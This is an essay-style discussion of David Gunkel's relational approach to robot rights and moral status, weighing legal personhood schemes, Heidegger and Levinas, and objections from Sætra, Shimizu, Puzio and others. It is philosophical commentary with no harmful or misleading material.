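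The comparison with companies is apt, but it shows only that whether legal personhood protects makers or victims depends on the rules that come with it. If lawmakers made a robot liable for damage and let its maker leave it without money, the victim would win in court and collect nothing. But company law also lets an injured customer sue one company instead of tracing thousands of shareholders, and lawmakers can require insurance or make the owners pay in cases of abuse. Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale come close to this view when they say that the proper question is what granting or denying rights would mean for the people who own, use, develop, profit from or live with these systems. Gunkel finds this kind of forecast too speculative, but because the groups are named, researchers could investigate much of it.

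One reviewer complains that robot builders seem to have no will of their own in Gunkel's book. Gunkel describes a "robot invasion" already under way as "a slow and steady incursion" (p. 159), which leaves out the people who designed, ordered and sold the robots. Smith takes nearly the opposite view, and thinks Gunkel's ultimate concern is that human beings take responsibility for what they make. Gunkel may well want this, but "invasion" is an odd word for products that companies choose to launch, and a court can't use a general call for responsibility to decide whether the designer, the owner or the operator should pay.

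### Classes between tool and person

Idaho and Utah have tried to settle the question by passing laws declaring that AI is not a legal person, as Ning and Ding note in *Beyond Tools and Persons* (2026). The same laws deny personhood to animals and to parts of the natural environment. Ning and Ding see these laws as reactive, and as a sign that lawmakers have no category between "tool" and "person".

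Ning and Ding propose a graduated scheme instead. Assessors would rate each system as minimal, moderate or deep on four dimensions: computing, physical action, social relations and thinking. A factory arm has almost no social role, so stricter product liability would be enough. The makers of a companion robot or an AI tutor would owe duties of care to the people who rely on it, and the robot itself might have limited protections, for example against arbitrary deactivation. Ning and Ding justify the robot's protections by the interests of its users, since an elderly person who loses a companion robot is the one who suffers. Only a system rated deep on all four dimensions would get "qualified legal personhood", a bundle of rights and duties that they compare to a company's.

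Gunkel was already sceptical of such intermediate categories in 2023. After discussing slavery and several other hybrids, he concluded that they might be worse than the problems they were meant to solve (p. 160). His specific complaints about slavery don't transfer well to this scheme, which involves no masters or Roman punishments, but he could still object that it keeps things at the bottom and persons at the top and merely adds a step between them. Manufacturers would rate their own products first and independent auditors would check the ratings, but Ning and Ding admit that firms would have reasons to understate how far their products reach into people's lives. They also concede that nobody has yet validated the combined ratings and that expectations of robots differ between cultures.

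Requiring a body causes another difficulty. The software in charge of Bayern's company might sign contracts worth millions and never qualify for legal personhood, because it does nothing physical. Yet Ning and Ding want personhood to make accountability clear, and people would obviously need clear accountability for a system that makes large contracts on its own. Ning and Ding acknowledge that trading algorithms and similar systems may need different definitions.

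In one respect, though, the scheme is closer to Gunkel than his verdict on hybrids would suggest, because a robot's class can depend on how its owner lives with it. If a robot bought to clean the floor became an elderly owner's main companion, it would move up a class even though nobody had changed its parts or code.

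## Putting the relation first, and the objections to it

In his last chapter, Gunkel tries to explain how a robot's standing could change while its parts and code stay the same, starting with Heidegger's example of a hammer.

### From the hammer to the Thing

Heidegger thought that we can encounter a hammer in two ways. It is "ready-to-hand" while a carpenter uses it without wondering what it is. If the head comes loose, the carpenter stops and looks at the hammer as an object with a weight, a shape and a defect. The hammer is then "present-at-hand", as it also is for a physicist who weighs it or a philosopher who defines it.

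Gunkel argues that we turn the hammer into an object both when we use it and when we study it. When we use it, it counts only as equipment for our purposes (p. 25). When we study it, we fix it in words as something "standing opposite and available to a subject" (p. 165). Calling something a thing in the ordinary sense therefore already places it beneath a person.

Heidegger would probably have disagreed about use. He thought a carpenter absorbed in the work is not yet a subject facing an object, and that this split appears only when something interrupts the work. But even an absorbed carpenter treats the hammer as existing for carpentry, which may be enough for Gunkel's argument.

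Gunkel uses "Thing", with a capital T, for a being before anyone has made it an object. He calls it "a monstrous excrescence that escapes the conceptual grasp of existing categories" (pp. 166–167), and robots are his most visible example. He doesn't mean a third class, like the Roman slave, between persons and things, because such a class would leave the other two in place.

If describing a being already turns it into an object, nobody can find out how to treat a Thing by examining it. Gunkel therefore needs an ethics that does not depend on first knowing what a being is, and he takes it from Levinas.

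### Ethics before ontology

Levinas calls ethics, not ontology, "first philosophy" (p. 171). When a stranger knocks at my door, I can't avoid responding, because ignoring the knock is also a response. Levinas calls the source of this demand to respond the "face", by which he means more than someone's visible features.

In *関係に基づいた非-人間的なものへの道徳的地位の付与とその難点* ("Granting moral status to the non-human on the basis of relations, and its difficulties"), Tachibana (2023) identifies two ideas that Gunkel borrows from Levinas. One is the priority of ethics. The other is that we do others an injustice when we turn them into copies of ourselves, which is why Gunkel doesn't defend robots by pointing out how human they seem.

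Gunkel carries over from *Robot Rights* the claim that we respond to a being before we know what it is, and that how we treat it then settles what we take it to be (p. 171). This reverses the usual order. He writes that "the relationship comes first and takes precedence over the individual relata" (p. 172), or parties to the relationship.

Puzio (2024), in *Not Relational Enough?*, recounts that Sony's AIBO robot dogs began to break down after production of spare parts ended, and that owners held funerals for them. On the properties approach, we would ask whether AIBO can feel anything, conclude that it can't, and regard the funerals as touching but mistaken.

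Gunkel would start with the day the robot dog arrived. Suppose its owner switches it on, it walks over to her, and she strokes its head before she has formed any opinion about its inner life. She names it and takes care not to step on it. A year later a visitor asks why she fusses over it, and she says that the dog knows her and is happy when she comes home. She gives these as her reasons, but the behavior came first. Her neighbor, who had the same model and put it back in its box after a week, calls it a toy with motors in it.

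Putting the relation first is plausible for some facts about AIBO and not for others. Whether it is a companion or clutter does depend on how people live with it, just as a watch is an heirloom only if a family treats it as one. But if one AIBO could feel pain, another of the same model could feel it too, even in a neighbor's box. Gunkel can reply that we only ever know how a being appears to us. That supports a claim about what we take AIBO to be, but his critics doubt that what we take it to be is enough to give it moral status.

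### Relativism

The philosopher Kęstutis Mosakas asks how Gunkel and Coeckelbergh can avoid an extreme relativism in which no moral judgment is objectively true and everything is permitted. Vincent Müller has made a similar objection. If moral status depends on relationships, Sony's robot dog AIBO seems to have it in one house and lack it next door, without either household being wrong.

According to Shimizu, Gunkel answers that relativism need not mean a lack of standards (pp. 173–174). He cites Robert Scott, who takes relativism to mean that people must establish their standards together and keep renewing them. He also adopts Charles Ess's "ethical pluralism", a position between absolutism and relativism in which cultures share certain norms but interpret and apply them differently. Most cultures value privacy, for example, but some think of it as belonging to individuals and others to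 families or groups.

Pluralism is a reasonable position, but it depends on shared norms, and Gunkel doesn't explain where they come from. In January 2022, journalists in Oslo asked a Taliban spokesman about girls' education, and he replied that these were Western perspectives that did not apply to the Taliban. To say he was wrong, a pluralist needs a norm that protects Afghan girls whatever their rulers have agreed. Standards that people establish together won't provide it if the girls are excluded, and Gunkel stresses that the powerful decide who counts. Levinas could have supplied such a norm, since for him every human face makes a demand on us, but Gunkel has removed the restriction to human beings without saying which faces now count.

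Sætra (2021), in *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights*, shows why this matters. In the film *Cast Away*, a man stranded on an island befriends a volleyball, and many children are devoted to a security blanket. If sincere attachment is enough for moral status, the volleyball and the blanket have it. If it isn't, someone has to decide which attachments count and by what criteria. Parents have good reason not to throw the blanket away, but that reason is the child's distress. The obvious explanation of why the blanket doesn't matter for its own sake is that it feels nothing, but Gunkel can't start from there. His reply to Mosakas shows that a relational ethics can have standards, but not that it has a way to tell good standards from bad ones.

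### Human beings at the center

Advocates of the relational approach often present it as a way past anthropocentrism, or human-centeredness. Sætra distinguishes two forms. In the ethical form, only humans matter morally, or they matter far more than anything else. In the axiological form, other beings can matter too, but only because humans value them. He thinks Gunkel avoids the ethical form but not the axiological one, because on Gunkel's account a robot's standing comes entirely from how people perceive and treat it. What happens inside the robot makes no difference, so the "relation" has only one side. Gunkel had rejected Darling's proposal to protect social robots, calling it "thoroughly anthropocentric" because it depended on how "we" see things, and Sætra makes the same criticism of him.

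Gunkel largely accepts the description but denies that it is a criticism (pp. 175–176). He argues that ethics is something human beings do, so no ethics could avoid human perceptions and values. Elsewhere he compares the objection to blaming physicists for relying on human concepts. He also rejects the label "anthropocentric", because he wants to deconstruct the opposition between human-centered and other theories.

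The comparison with physics works against him. Physicists use human concepts to measure an electron's mass, but they don't give the electron its mass by how they treat it. Similarly, someone who thinks a dog's pain matters is making a human judgment, but the pain matters because of how it feels to the dog, and it would matter even if nobody cared about the dog. Humans inevitably make the judgments in ethics, but it doesn't follow that a being's moral status must come from human responses, which is the claim Sætra attacks.

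However, Sætra doesn't think anthropocentrism is necessarily bad, and suggests that relational thinkers might openly defend a weak form of it. If Gunkel did so, he would have to give up an objection to Darling but could keep most of his own view.

### Properties before and after the relation

Sætra also argues that the relational approach still relies on properties, because how we relate to a being depends on what it is like. For example, manufacturers give social robots features that encourage people to bond with them. He also raises a dilemma about Paro, the robot seal. If only actual relationships count, a person may have duties to the Paro they know but none to the one in the next room. If potential relationships are enough, every Paro counts, but the ability to attract relationships is itself a property.

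Gunkel grants that properties play a part in moral decisions but says that we appeal to them only afterwards, to justify a response we have already made (p. 178). AIBO's owner, for instance, does not mention that it "knows" her until the visitor asks.

This answers part of the objection, because a cause is different from a reason. The dog's movements may have caused the owner to stroke it even if she would not give them as grounds for its moral status. Gunkel can therefore admit that a robot's features shape our responses from the start and still maintain that we only later consider the properties philosophers argue about, such as sentience.

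But people don't only use such properties to defend what they already do. Until the 1980s, many surgeons operated on newborns with little or no anesthetic, partly because they believed that newborns hardly felt pain. Research on the babies' stress responses helped to change the practice. Gunkel could reply that doctors investigated the question only because they already cared about babies, and he may be right, but a discovery about the babies still corrected how doctors treated them.

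Tachibana finds that Levinas's ethics also relies on a property. In *Totality and Infinity*, Levinas writes that to recognize another is to recognize a hunger. So the other who makes demands on me seems to need a vulnerable body that depends on food. That might include animals, but it fits a robot badly. Gunkel therefore can't simply borrow Levinas's ethics to escape the properties approach.

One reviewer of the book proposes that how we treat a being affects what it is for us, but that its characteristics also affect how we treat it. On this view, a relationship arises from its participants and then changes them. This fits both AIBO and the newborns, but if Gunkel accepted it, he could no longer say that the relationship simply comes first.

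The same reviewer complains that Gunkel never explains what a relation is. Using something as a tool is presumably a way of relating to it, so a defender of the old distinction could say that our relationships are what produce persons and things. The reviewer also suspects that anyone who decides how to respond to a face already relies on moral beliefs, a difficulty Gunkel had raised against his rivals in 2012. Another reviewer found the whole chapter sketched out and slightly disappointing after six thorough ones, but allowed that detailed instructions might not suit deconstruction. That excuses the lack of instructions, but it hardly excuses Gunkel from defining the concept on which everything else depends.

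### A familiar robot and a human stranger

Shimizu asks whether the relational approach describes how we make moral judgments or prescribes how we should make them. Gunkel presents it as a description of how our moral judgments first take shape within relationships. Read that way, it avoids relativism because it doesn't imply that every relationship is a good guide. But it also no longer competes with the properties approach, since a psychologist could accept it and still believe that only sentient beings have moral status.

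Shimizu doubts that Gunkel can stop at description, because "moral status" is a normative term. To say that a being has moral status is to say that everyone ought to take it into account. Shimizu therefore suggests separating the demands that such a being places on everyone from those that a robot may place only on a person who has come to care about it.

Shimizu then imagines someone who would rather save a familiar robot than a stranger's life. Suppose the owner of an AIBO robot dog has time during a fire to carry out the dog or help a visitor she has never met, but not both. Her relationship with the dog draws her to it, but she also believes that the visitor can suffer and the dog can't, which gives her a reason to help the visitor.

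Shimizu expects Gunkel to say that it isn't wrong to feel drawn to the robot, because this is how our ethics takes shape. That may be true of the feeling, but the owner needs to know what to do. If properties only justify decisions after the fact, she could save the dog and look for a justification later, and she would find no grounds in Gunkel's account for thinking she had chosen badly. Most people would say that she had, and would cite the visitor's life as the reason.

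Shimizu's distinction explains why she feels torn, but doesn't settle the matter either. Shimizu holds that the personal demand neither outranks the universal one nor conflicts with it, yet in the fire she can't satisfy both. The natural solution is to let the universal demand take priority when a life is at stake, which leaves the hardest cases to be decided by the properties approach.

Levinas had more to say about such conflicts than Gunkel does. Tachibana points out that for Levinas I am never alone with the other, because there is always a "third party", someone else to whom I am responsible. I then have to compare people who each make an unlimited demand on me, which Levinas calls the work of justice. Gunkel adopts Levinas's idea of the encounter with the face but leaves out the third party. Tachibana thinks Gunkel needs the third party even more than Levinas did, because Levinas could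 assume that everyone he was comparing was human.

A related worry is that attachment to robots might weaken our concern for people. Gunkel has replied by quoting the theologian Anne Foerst, who observes that we may care more about our own sick dog than about a million deaths in a distant earthquake. But Foerst also says that the ethical stance is to treat everyone as a person, even though we fail to do so. This gives her a standard for criticizing our attachments, and Gunkel's account needs one too.

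### Later relational approaches

Puzio thinks that Gunkel and Coeckelbergh are only "modestly relational" because they begin with a separate human and robot and then bring them into a relationship. In Puzio's "eco-relational" approach, the two are involved with each other from the beginning. The "eco" comes from the Greek word for house, which here means a house shared by people, animals and machines.

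This changes what it means to have a property. Puzio treats intelligence as something a body does in particular surroundings, as when birds find their way back to feeding places by a felt sense of the landscape. It would be silly to call a dolphin unintelligent because it can't use a computer. Puzio makes the same point about action. When a surgeon operates with a robot such as the da Vinci system, each adjusts to the other, and together they perform procedures that neither could alone. Puzio calls this a hybrid action and sees in it a form of non-human agency.

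The surgical example shows that what people can do depends on their machines. It gives less support to the idea that the robot is a moral agent. If the patient is injured, the court will still want to know what the surgeon, the hospital and the manufacturer did, because it can't divide the blame just by knowing that the surgeon and the robot acted together.

Joshua Gellers, who has written on rights for robots and for nature, replied to Puzio in a commentary called "Not Ecological Enough". He objected that Puzio revised individual concepts instead of starting from a whole ethical system such as deep ecology, passed over disagreements within environmental ethics and Ubuntu, and misrepresented earlier relational work. He also called for a robot ethics more sensitive to ecology.

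Puzio (2024), in *From an Eco-Relational Approach to Ecologically Responsible Robot Ethics*, answers that the aim was to criticize robot ethics from within, without bringing in another theory. Puzio accepts the ecological demand but finds Gellers's combination of properties and relations too vague to apply. Puzio's most important concession is that philosophers still have to work out which relationships are valuable, since on some definitions almost anything is a relationship. The reviewer found the same gap in Gunkel's book, and Puzio's approach makes it more pressing, because if we are entangled with everything, we can't use entanglement alone to decide what deserves moral concern.

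Pasandi and Pasandi (2026) make a more practical proposal in *Alignment Is Not Enough*. They compared seven frameworks for governing AI and found that all of them treat every encounter with an AI system as tool use. They propose sorting systems into four tiers instead. The lowest tier includes search engines. The second contains systems that learn a user's preferences, such as recommendation algorithms, and their makers should explain how the systems adapt. The third contains systems that remember users and respond to their emotions, and their designers should answer for the attachments that result. Companions such as Replika are in the highest tier, where Pasandi and Pasandi call for "graduated moral consideration". Assessing a system's likely effects on relationships would help identify its tier.

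Regulators can use this more easily than anything in Gunkel's last chapter, because they can check whether a product has a lasting memory or a romantic persona. But Sætra would point out that these are properties of the product. Pasandi and Pasandi also cite an experiment with 1,163 participants, in which a physical body, helpful behavior, autonomous decisions and emotional expression made people more inclined to give an AI moral consideration. They take this result as support for a relational approach, but it supports Sætra's position at least as well, since people were responding to the AI's properties.

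The proposal also shifts the ethics toward protecting users. Pasandi and Pasandi don't claim that any current system is conscious, and they justify even the highest tier by a company's power over users who have become attached to its product. They cite a Harvard Business School study that found users' mental health got worse after Replika's maker changed the companion's personality. Those users have a complaint against the company whether or not Replika has moral status.
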